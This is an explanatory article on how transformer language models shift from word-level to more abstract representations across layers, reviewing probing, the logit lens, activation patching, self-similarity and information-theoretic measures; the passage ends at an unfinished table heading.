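# How transformer language models move from word-level to abstract representations across their layers

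## Tokens, layers and the tools used to compare them

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. It represents each piece of the text as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector begins as a fixed entry in a table, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money start with identical numbers. A stack of layers then rewrites the vectors, and by the last layer they support a prediction that fits the whole passage. Researchers who study these layers want to know where the vectors stop representing particular words and begin to represent something more abstract, such as a meaning that different wordings share. They disagree largely because they use different measures.

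### One sentence through a decoder

To show non-experts how transformer language models work, *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) runs the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" through Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. A program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" becomes four tokens, the last of which is "um". The cuts need not follow grammar or syllables, and they vary by model. For example, one of OpenAI's tokenizers splits "tiktoken is great!" into "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!", with each space attached to the word after it (*How to count tokens with tiktoken*).

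The model then looks up each token's embedding, a fixed row of numbers in a table. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the table has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers each. The row for "um" is the same whatever word the "um" ends, so the model starts with no information about amphitheatres or Rome at that position.

Now come the layers. Write $x_i^{l}$ for the hidden state, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, with $x_i^{0}$ as the embedding. In a notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and leaving out a rescaling step, each layer makes two additions:

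$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attention}^{l}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each of its several heads compares the vector at position $i$ with the vectors at positions up to and including $i$, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies the vectors by a learned matrix and adds their weighted sum to the vector at position $i$. The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length.

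Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a hidden state is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Information that one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The embedding is therefore still part of the sum after the last layer, though later terms may be much larger. The unembedding matrix then converts each final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Rome" gets the highest score at the final "of".

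Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. This model can only guess the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A language model therefore needs its layers to use any earlier context. The number of layers varies between models (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 42 in Google's Gemma-2-9B), so comparisons often use relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total.

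### What a fixed vector already captures

Static word embeddings, which give each word a single vector regardless of the sentence around it, hold a surprising amount of information beyond spelling, so not all such information comes from the layers.

The best-known method is word2vec, introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013). One version, skip-gram, adjusts each word's vector to better predict the words that occur nearby. Its training uses no labels for gender or grammar, yet the vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is closer to "Queen" than to any other word. On a test of 19,544 such analogies, skip-gram vectors with 640 numbers each were 55% accurate on semantic questions (capitals, currencies, family terms) and 59% accurate on syntactic ones (plurals, tenses, comparatives), with synonyms counted as errors.

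*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) reached 75% on the same test by working directly from counts of how often words appear near each other. Ratios based on these counts reflect meaning. In a corpus of six billion tokens, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is about a twelfth as likely, while for "water" and "fashion" the ratio is close to one. GloVe fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, approximates the logarithm of how often the two words appear near each other. Differences between vectors therefore reflect these ratios.

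These vectors do not vary with context, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit", as Barenholtz (2026) points out in *World Properties without World Models*. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) acknowledges that they also fail on idiomatic phrases, whose meaning does not follow from their parts.

Earlier researchers showed that a linear predictor can recover the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from the hidden states of Llama-2, and took this as evidence of a model of the world. As a baseline, Barenholtz ran the same analysis on averaged static vectors for the names. These accounted for 50 to 59% of the variation in coordinates and 42 to 57% of the variation in year of death. The hidden states of Llama-2-7B at layer 24 of 32 accounted for clearly more, 88% and 78%. But the model's input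 embeddings, before any layer had run, already matched the static vectors on coordinates. A high score at layer 24 is therefore weak evidence that the layers added something new until one subtracts the score at layer 0.

### Encoders, decoders and the last token of a word

Llama and GPT are decoder models, which are trained to predict the next token. In a decoder, the causal mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Much of the older research on layers examines BERT, an encoder model that Google released in 2018. In an encoder, each position can draw on the text on both sides, and BERT is trained to fill in tokens that have been hidden in the text.

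This difference determines where to look for a word. In BERT, the position of each piece of "Colosseum" can draw on all the other pieces from the first layer on, whereas in a decoder the position of the first piece has no access to "um" at any layer. A decoder may guess how the word continues, but it has the whole word only once it reaches the last token, starting at the attention step of the first layer. For this reason, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which compared 25 models of both types, used the hidden state of the last piece whenever a tokenizer had split a word. Names are usually split. The tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models, splits 97% of the place and person names in Barenholtz's data into more than one token.

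Decoders and BERT also differ in which token each vector is used to predict. A decoder uses the final vector at "um" to predict the next token, "is", so the vector may stop resembling "um" in later layers. BERT uses each final vector to predict the token at that vector's own position. We should therefore not expect word identity to fade in the same way in both.

### Comparing vectors and training probes

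The simplest tool is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It needs no training, and it can show that a hidden state has moved away from its embedding or that two sentences have come to have similar states. But it reduces thousands of numbers to one, and a few of them can dominate the result. Li and Subramani found individual values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, compared with around 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Two vectors that share one such large value will have a high cosine similarity whatever their other values are.

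A probe tests whether hidden states encode a particular property. Researchers take hidden states from one layer, attach known labels such as "noun" or "past tense", and train a small classifier to predict the label. A linear probe only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant, so if it succeeds, the property can be extracted with little further computation. However, a probe can also succeed by memorising the label for each word. If the hidden state identifies the word "dog", the probe can learn that "dog" is a noun, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the hidden state encodes grammar.

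Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check. In their control task every word gets a random label from the same set and keeps it in all sentences, so that only memorisation can succeed. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They tried it on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a network older than BERT that also produces context-dependent word vectors:

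| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The more powerful probe gains a tenth of a point in accuracy but loses nearly all its selectivity. The bottom row is more troubling for comparing layers, because part of speech seems slightly better represented in layer 1 when measured by accuracy but clearly better represented in layer 2 when measured by selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suspect that probes on layer 1 rely on word identity, which is easier to access so close to the input.

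Selectivity also has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74% on a control task, although other evidence suggested that the probe was learning little on its own. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. The objection seems right, since the control labels depend only on which word is present, and hidden states contain that information. It matters most when word identity is the target. Li and Subramani could recover a word's dictionary form from early layers with 80 to 100% accuracy, yet selectivity was close to zero. This was almost inevitable, because recalling a word's dictionary form and recalling its random label are nearly the same memorization task. Conditional probing, a later refinement, scores only the usable information that a hidden state adds to the embedding.

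### Reading through the vocabulary, and intervening

The logit lens requires no trained classifier. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the model, skips the remaining layers and applies the unembedding to get a ranked list of tokens. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020 in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. In GPT-2, lists from early layers were often nonsense or shallow guesses, lists from later layers came steadily closer to the final output, and almost none looked like the input token. For the Colosseum prompt, Lincroft and colleagues found "Rome" among the top ten tokens at "um" in layer 40, although the next word in the text is "is".

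The lens misses information that the hidden state holds in some other form. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage that repeats the word "plasma", the model copied the word correctly, but "plasma" rose to the top of the list only in the last few layers. The information must have been somewhere in the model before that. The raw lens is weakest in the early layers, where *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes it as hard to trust. That paper relies instead on the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer. The drawback is that the model itself never performs this correction.

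None of these tools changes the model's computation. A probe is separate from the model, so it can detect a property that no later layer uses. The residual stream keeps whatever no layer removes, so a hidden state can easily carry information that has no further effect.

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects a model's output. Lincroft and colleagues ran the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saved the hidden state at "Tower" after layer 20. They then ran the Colosseum prompt and replaced the hidden state at "um" after the same layer with the saved one. The model answered "Paris". Nothing else about the second prompt had changed, so later layers must have used that vector to identify the landmark. Researchers can also patch something smaller, such as the output of a single MLP or a sparse feature, which is one of many learned directions into which a hidden state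 can be decomposed.

Activation patching can test whether a component is sufficient or necessary for a model's answer, depending on the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words. The test for sufficiency copies activations from the "Nobel Peace" run into a run on random words, one at a time. Only patching the neuron restores "Prize", because neither word is enough alone. The test for necessity copies activations from the random run into the "Nobel Peace" run, and patching the head, the neuron or either embedding destroys the answer.

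Both methods trace only the difference between the two prompts. Patching between a prompt about the Colosseum and one about the Eiffel Tower cannot show where the model represents that the sentence is in English, because both prompts are in English. Some models also have backup components that partly take over when a patch disables the usual one, so the usual one looks less important than it is.

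### Three senses of "new structure"

With these tools, the claim that a layer contains something its input embeddings did not can mean at least three things.

"Abstract" can mean that a hidden state holds information from the context that isn't in the token's own embedding. For example, the state at "um", the last token of "Colosseum", comes to hold information about the rest of the word. This is almost inevitable once attention has run, but how soon it happens and how much of the context it covers are open questions.

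It can also mean that a property has become easy to read. The tokens of a name determine which person it refers to, and so in principle the year that person died, but a linear probe cannot extract the year from the tokens. Barenholtz's figures for Llama-2-7B can be used to roughly separate the two senses. The embedding of a name's last token accounts for 31% of the variation in year of death. Averaging the embeddings of all its tokens raises that to 52%, because the average includes the rest of the name. The further rise to 78% at layer 24 must come from the layers' processing of the name.

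Finally, it can mean that later computation depends on the vector, as the switch from "Rome" to "Paris" shows for "um" at layer 20.

A vector can be new in one of these senses but not in another. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used worked examples to extract a vector for each of 12 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, and added it to the residual stream of six models. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, this made the model perform the task even though the logit lens could not recover the right answer at any layer of the unaltered run. In 3 combinations, the lens could recover the answer but adding the vector did not make the model perform the task. A small nonlinear probe could read the answer in five of the ten cases, but every decoder Nadaf tried failed in the other five. Adding the vector worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable through the lens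 only around layers 28 to 32. Part of this gap arises because the vector seems to carry the instruction, while the lens is used to read the answer. Even so, estimates of the depth at which the task appears in these models would differ by more than 20 layers depending on the tool.

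## How much of a word's fixed vector survives in later layers

By the last layer, the model may have added so much to a token's embedding that the embedding hardly matters. To test this, researchers compare a word's hidden states across many sentences. The hidden states still depend mainly on the word if they are nearly identical, and mainly on the context if they differ as much as those of unrelated words.

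### The same word in many sentences

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, made this comparison for ELMo and for 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2. In the test sentences "dog", for example, appears both in "A panda dog is running on the road" and in "A dog is trying to get bacon off his back". A word's self-similarity in layer $l$ is the average cosine similarity between its hidden states $h_j^l$ over all pairs of its $n$ occurrences:

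$$\text{SelfSim}_l(w) = \frac{1}{n^2 - n} \sum_{j} \sum_{k \neq j} \cos(h_j^l, h_k^l)$$

A layer that ignored context would give every word a self-similarity of 1. Lower scores are harder to interpret because hidden states are anisotropic, meaning that they point in a narrow range of directions. In GPT-2, two random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random words average 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's vectors in different contexts are less similar to each other than the vectors of random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts each layer's random-word average from its self-similarity scores.

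After this correction, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. The words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which have few distinct senses. So the models were not just assigning each word one of a few stored senses. The variety of contexts a word appears in seems to affect this variation more than the number of its meanings does.

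Some of this decline comes from the measure, cosine similarity. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated how much each dimension, or each of the 768 numbers in a hidden state, contributes to it. In two layers of XLNet, a model from the same period, a single dimension supplied more than 99% of the similarity between random words. In layer 11 of BERT, deleting one dimension almost completely changed which pairs of words counted as similar. These "rogue dimensions" did not have a correspondingly large influence on the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel attribute both the anisotropy and the low self-similarity in later layers to them. When they standardized each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, cosine similarity agreed with human judgments of word similarity about as well in late layers as in early ones.

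*Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) points out that anisotropy can be high without rogue dimensions, so they are not the only possible cause. But any curve of raw cosine similarity that falls with depth needs to be checked in this way.

Ethayarajh also estimated how well the best possible static vector could stand in for a word's hidden states. Stack the $n$ hidden states into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, in descending order. The maximum explainable variance is the share that lies along a single direction:

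$$\text{MEV}_l(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Ethayarajh estimated the largest share of the variance in a word's contextual vectors that a single static vector could explain. The share would be 100% if a static vector were a perfect replacement. After subtracting the same quantity for random words, Ethayarajh got less than 5% on average in every layer of every model tested, and concluded that static vectors would be a poor replacement.

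The 5% figure probably understates how much of a word's hidden states a static vector can capture. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, even random words have an average cosine similarity of 0.6, so the formula should give at least about 0.6 before any correction, provided the vectors have similar lengths. Ethayarajh reports around 0.3. The gap makes sense if the calculation first subtracted each word's average hidden state, as principal component analysis normally does. The 5% would then describe how a word's hidden states vary around their average and leave out the average itself, which is the part a static vector would capture best.

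### Turning hidden states back into static vectors

A more direct test is to build a static vector for each word from its hidden states and compare it with word2vec or GloVe. Ethayarajh did this using the first principal component of each word's hidden states. Vectors from BERT's first layer beat GloVe on seven of nine benchmarks, and lower layers generally did better than upper ones. Vectors from GPT-2's first layer beat GloVe on only one benchmark.

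GPT-2's poor result seems to depend on the method. In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) averaged each word's hidden states over many sentences. The resulting vectors from the 12-layer GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.45 with human ratings on the SimLex-999 similarity test, compared with 0.37 for GloVe, but they scored below GloVe on one of the other three tests.

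They also found that the best layer depends on how many sentences are averaged. With 10,000 sentences in total, or about five per word, layer 1 of the 12-layer BERT was best on all four tests. With a million, the best layers were 1, 1, 3 and 4. The shift was larger in the 24-layer BERT, whose best layer on SimLex-999 moved from 1 to 6 to 15 as the number of sentences rose from 100,000 to 500,000 to a million. The score improved only from 0.504 to 0.524, so the exact best layer means little. Later layers still hold information about the word, but their vectors vary more with context, and averaging removes some of that variation.

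Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, carried out a similar study on separate BERT models for English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish. They averaged each word's vectors over up to 100 sentences, then tested each layer. Some of their results:

| Task | Embedding layer | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, English | 0.503 | 0.513 (layer 1) | 0.390 |
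| Word similarity, Finnish | 0.445 | 0.466 (layer 1) | 0.286 |
| Analogies, English | 0.220 | 0.293 (layers 2 and 4) | 0.229 |
| Word translation, English–German | 0.310 | 0.400 (layer 3) | 0.287 |
| Word translation, German–Finnish | 0.211 | 0.303 (layer 5) | 0.236 |

The similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, the analogy scores are the share of correct answers, and the translation scores reach 1 if the right translation always ranks first. Every peak falls between layers 1 and 5. Averaging over several lower layers worked better than using any single layer, which suggests that information about words is spread across several layers. The best vectors also beat fastText, a static method related to word2vec, on similarity in three of four languages and on English analogies.

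The embedding column suggests that lower layers add less knowledge of words than people often infer from these results. For English word similarity, the first layer improves on the embeddings by only 0.01. In the 12-layer RoBERTa, a variant of BERT that Bommasani and colleagues tested with 100,000 sentences, no layer improved on the embeddings in any of the four tests. Scores on analogies and translation, however, rise noticeably over the first few layers. Because all of these tasks rely on cosine similarity, rogue dimensions may account for some of the decline in higher layers.

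### Lexemes and inflections in 25 models

Li and Subramani used probes, which don't rely on cosine similarity, to follow two properties of a word through the layers. One is its lexeme, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share. The other is its inflection, such as the past tense that "walked" and "jumped" share. They trained two probes for each property at each layer, using sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish from grammatically labeled corpora.

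The linear probe is a ridge regression. Let $X$ hold the hidden states of the training words, one per row, and let $Y$ hold their labels, with a 1 in the column of the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The probe's weights are

$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^{\top} Y$$

where $\lambda = 0.01$ discourages very large weights. The second probe is a small MLP with one hidden layer of 64 units, which can also pick up properties that no linear probe could read. Results for the linear probe on four English-language models, at the start, middle and end of the network, show the general pattern. The last column gives accuracy on the control task for inflection, which follows from subtracting the published selectivity from the accuracy.

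| Model | Lexeme (%) | Inflection (%) | Control task for inflection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 86 → 67 → 51 | 93 → 98 → 95 | 59 → 42 → 34 |
| GPT-2 Small | 84 → 67 → 53 | 94 → 97 → 91 | 59 → 43 → 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98 → 87 → 77 | 94 → 97 → 95 | 93 → 56 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 → 80 → 75 | 91 → 97 → 96 | 87 → 49 → 47 |

In English, lexeme accuracy starts high and declines in later layers, more steeply in encoders than in large decoders. Inflection accuracy stays above 90% almost everywhere. The other languages are similar, except that inflection accuracy in Turkish is mostly between 80 and 90%.

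Li and Subramani describe the fall in lexeme accuracy as largest in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. In their detailed results, however, only the MLP probes fall as low as 0.23 to 0.44 on Turkish in the last layer, while the linear probes still score between 0.61 and 0.80. From a quarter of the way through the network to its end, linear accuracy drops further in German than in Turkish. The MLP probe may be too small, because it has to distinguish thousands of lexemes using 64 hidden units. The same problem affects the claim that lexemes become harder to read linearly but remain available to a nonlinear probe. Halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP probe is more accurate than the linear probe (86% versus 80%), but in the last layer it is less accurate (57% versus 75%).

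A more basic problem is that selectivity for lexemes is low, never exceeding about 0.18 in English or 0.22 in Russian with linear probes. High lexeme accuracy in early layers therefore shows that the hidden state identifies the word form, but not that the model treats "walk" and "walked" as forms of one word. A better test would train the probe on "walk" and "walks" and check whether it assigns "walked" to the same lexeme.

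Another objection, which Li and Subramani raise themselves, is that the two tasks differ in difficulty. The English data have 7,848 lexemes but only eight types of inflection, and the German data have 24,140 lexemes and nine types. Rare lexemes account for many of the errors. A small loss of information might therefore greatly reduce lexeme accuracy while leaving inflection accuracy unchanged.

The control task for inflection, shown in the last column of the table, has as few labels as the real task, but a probe can solve it only by recognising the word form. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the control task drops from 87% at the input to 49% halfway through the model, while accuracy on real inflection rises. The number of classes cannot explain that difference, so word identity does become harder to read linearly with depth.

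Two further experiments in the study support this. Probes that read only the output of the attention heads recovered the lexeme with 20 to 40% accuracy in the middle layers, compared with 60 to 90% from the residual stream, as one would expect if word identity persists mainly because the residual stream carries it forward. In copies of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training, lexeme accuracy was highest early in training and declined later, particularly in the deeper layers. The models apparently learn to make word identity less prominent as they get better at prediction.

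None of this shows that later layers use either property. Li and Subramani added vectors to the hidden states to change, say, a past tense into an "-ing" form. In most models, this changed their own probe's prediction nearly every time, but they didn't look at the text the model would then produce.

### Splitting a vector into word, class and combination

Probe accuracy does not indicate how much of a hidden state is due to the word. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured this more directly, using words that belong to more than one grammatical class. "Walk", for instance, can be a noun or a verb. For each word $i$ in each class $c$, they averaged the hidden states over at least ten sentences and split the average $M[i,c]$ into four parts:

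$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all words and classes. The item part $\alpha(i)$ is what the noun "walk" and the verb "walk" have in common. The class part $\beta(c)$ is what all the verbs share. The interaction $\gamma(i,c)$ is whatever is particular to "walk" as a verb and does not follow from the other parts.

An invented example with two words and vectors of two numbers makes this concrete:

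| | Noun | Verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (7, 3) | (9, 7) | (8, 5) |
| run | (3, 3) | (1, 7) | (2, 5) |
| Average | (5, 3) | (5, 7) | (5, 5) |

The overall average $\mu$ is (5, 5). The average for "walk" is (8, 5), so its item part is (3, 0). The average for verbs is (5, 7), so the class part for verbs is (0, 2). Adding both parts to the overall average gives a predicted vector of (8, 7) for "walk" as a verb. The actual vector is (9, 7), which leaves an interaction of (1, 0). The squared lengths of the parts are 9, 4 and 1, so the item part makes up 64% of the structure, the class part 29% and the interaction 7%.

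At the embedding layer, "walk" has the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb, so the two columns would be identical and the item part would make up 100%. Any class part or interaction must therefore come from later layers.

Houghton and colleagues applied this to six small decoders, three from the Pythia family and three they had trained on the amount of English a child might encounter. They used 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. To keep chance differences between sentences from counting as interaction, they divided the sentences into two halves and counted only the interaction that appeared in both halves. They also rescaled each dimension to limit the effect of rogue dimensions.

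The interaction between item and class made up less than 1% of the structure at the embedding layer and grew with depth. At the deepest layer, it made up 10 to 24% for nouns and verbs, and 5 to 9% for subjects and objects. The item part remained the largest, at 66% or more. After the item part and the shared class direction were removed, a probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90 to 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. So a model does more than add a general "verb" vector to a fixed vector for "walk" when it represents "walk" as a verb.

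The interaction does not seem to come only from the different words that precede "walk" in its two uses. Houghton and colleagues tried to predict it from the hidden state at the preceding position, and could account for only 8 to 21% of it at the deepest layer. In their experiments with an artificial language, small networks with a nonlinear function sometimes developed an interaction even when the language contained none, so finding one does not prove that English words have idiosyncratic grammar. However, the interaction in those networks was typically well below 1%, much smaller than in the language models.

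These percentages exclude variation between sentences. When it is included, the item part accounts for 19 to 38% of the variation among hidden states at the deepest layer, the class part for 1 to 3%, and the interaction for 2 to 8%. The other 56 to 72% is specific to the sentence. The item share is a better estimate of what a static vector could capture than Ethayarajh's 5%, because it counts the word's average. This share was smaller in the larger models of each family. For nouns and verbs, it fell from 36% to 26% in one family and from 22% to 19% in the other. All six models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the share may be lower still in current models.

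### Are early layers static?

Early layers behave like static embeddings in that their hidden states identify the word, and averaging those states for each word gives vectors that do as well as word2vec or GloVe on many tests of word meaning. But a word can have a stable average vector at some layer without that vector resembling its embedding. Vulić and colleagues compared how the same 7,000 words are arranged relative to one another in different layers of BERT, and found that the arrangements grew less alike the further apart the layers were. Much of the 19 to 38% that depends on the word at the deepest layer may therefore have been added by the layers, so that figure is at best an upper limit on how much of the original vector remains.

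Word identity can also be harder to recover from the embeddings than from later layers. In Li and Subramani's Russian data, the linear probe recovers the lexeme from the embeddings of Qwen2.5-7B with 32% accuracy, but reaches 96% a quarter of the way through the network. When a word is split into pieces, the probe reads only the last piece, whose embedding often does not identify the word. Such words have no fixed vector to preserve, so the early layers have to build a representation of the whole word. The decline in later layers can also reverse. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the readability of token identity both rises and falls with depth.

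## What a layer adds beyond the embedding: part of speech in RoBERTa

Word identity becomes harder to read from a layer with depth. If we measure what a layer adds by subtracting the embedding's probe score from the layer's, the result therefore mixes what the layer has gained from context with what it has lost about the word. Part of speech is a good test case because it depends on both the word and its context. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, whereas "run" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence.

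### Why no layer can hold more than the sentence

There is a more basic puzzle about what "adding" could mean. Let $T$ be a word's part of speech and $R$ its hidden state. The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the part of speech, in bits, before one sees anything, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after one sees the hidden state. The mutual information is the difference:

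$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, applying a function $f$ to a sentence $S$ can never increase this quantity:

$$I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S)$$

A transformer's layers are such a function, so no hidden state can hold more information about grammar than the sentence itself.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information as the sentence. They assumed only that no two sentences produce the same vector, which is very likely when each vector consists of hundreds of real numbers. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from the vectors, and with it anything the sentence determines. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well context determines a word's part of speech in English, and would reveal nothing about BERT.

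The argument does not apply to the embedding, because "run" has the same embedding in every sentence. A word's vector can gain information when attention first brings in the context. After that, mutual information gives no reason to distinguish layer 1 from layer 12.

Real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes on a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, and compared them with probes on static fastText vectors. In English, the initial uncertainty about part of speech was 3.61 bits. The fastText probe reduced it to 0.39 bits and the BERT probe to 0.23, a gain of 0.16. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. With perfect probes a negative gain would be impossible, because BERT's vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. BERT's vectors contained the information, but the probe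 failed to extract it from limited training data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", but did not attempt one.

### Information that a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers such a definition. Its motivating example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with an opponent's plans but is of little use to anyone who cannot decrypt it. The remedy is to specify which functions the reader may use. Call this set $\mathcal{V}$; it might contain every linear probe, for instance. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the V-entropy:

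$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[r](y)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the property and $R$ the representation, while $y$ and $r$ are their values for one particular word. The term $f[r](y)$ is the probability that the function $f$ gives to the correct label after reading $r$. The negative logarithm turns this into a penalty, which is 0 bits for complete confidence in the correct label and 1 bit for a probability of one half. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the penalty over all words, and $\inf$ takes the lowest average that the functions in $\mathcal{V}$ can approach. V-information is the reduction in this penalty:

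$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the penalty for a reader that sees nothing.

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is more limited, processing the input can increase V-information, as decrypting a message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the processing creates no information and only makes existing information more usable.

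Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this idea in *Conditional probing* to reply to Pimentel and colleagues. They accept the theorem but deny that probing aims to estimate mutual information. In their view, a layer adds something when it makes a property easier for a probe of limited power to predict.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) takes a similar approach but limits the reader's training data. It measures the information that a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples. With very few examples, BERT's long vectors can make the learner overfit and predict worse. As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches V-information under certain technical conditions. Both sides of the dispute therefore now have a measure that processing can increase, although each measure depends on the choice of reader.

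### Conditional probing, step by step

V-information explains how a layer can add usable information, but subtracting the embedding's V-information from the layer's combines what the layer gains with what it loses. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the embedding to both probes. Let $B$ be the word's embedding and $\phi(X)$ the word's vector at some layer, computed from the sentence $X$.

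1. Train a probe on $B$ followed by a row of zeros, which fills the space where the layer's vector would go. Its average penalty on new text estimates $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B)$.
2. Train another probe on $B$ followed by $\phi(X)$. Its penalty estimates $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$.
3. Subtract the two penalties to get the conditional V-information:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B) = \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B)}_{\text{penalty from step 1}} - \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))}_{\text{penalty from step 2}}$$

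The ordinary comparison differs only in step 2, where the probe sees $\phi(X)$ alone.

For example, suppose a ten-word text contains "dog" four times, always as a noun, "eat" four times, always as a verb, and "run" twice, once as a noun and once as a verb. Suppose also that a layer holds only the part that depends on context, as a single number that is 1 when "run" is a noun, −1 when "run" is a verb, and 0 for every other word.

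| What the probe sees | Average uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 |
| Embedding | 0.2 |
| Layer | 0.8 |
| Embedding and layer | 0.0 |

The embedding identifies the part of speech of the eight unambiguous words but leaves one bit of uncertainty for each "run", or 0.2 bits per word on average. The layer identifies it only for "run". The ordinary comparison gives the layer a score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 bits, as if it had only destroyed information. The conditional comparison gives it 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 bits, which is all the uncertainty that the embedding left.

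### What RoBERTa's layers add

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on English text to test for five properties: coarse part of speech (17 tags), finer-grained English part-of-speech tags, dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to the word that governs it, such as subject), named entities, and sentiment.

They began with ELMo, for which Hewitt and Liang had found higher accuracy at layer 1 but higher selectivity at layer 2. The ordinary comparison gives part-of-speech gains of 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. The conditional comparison gives 0.22 and 0.20, which halves layer 1's lead, so Hewitt and Liang were at least partly right to suspect that easier access to word identity was helping layer 1.

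RoBERTa has twelve layers above its embeddings. The gains below, in bits, follow from the published penalties:

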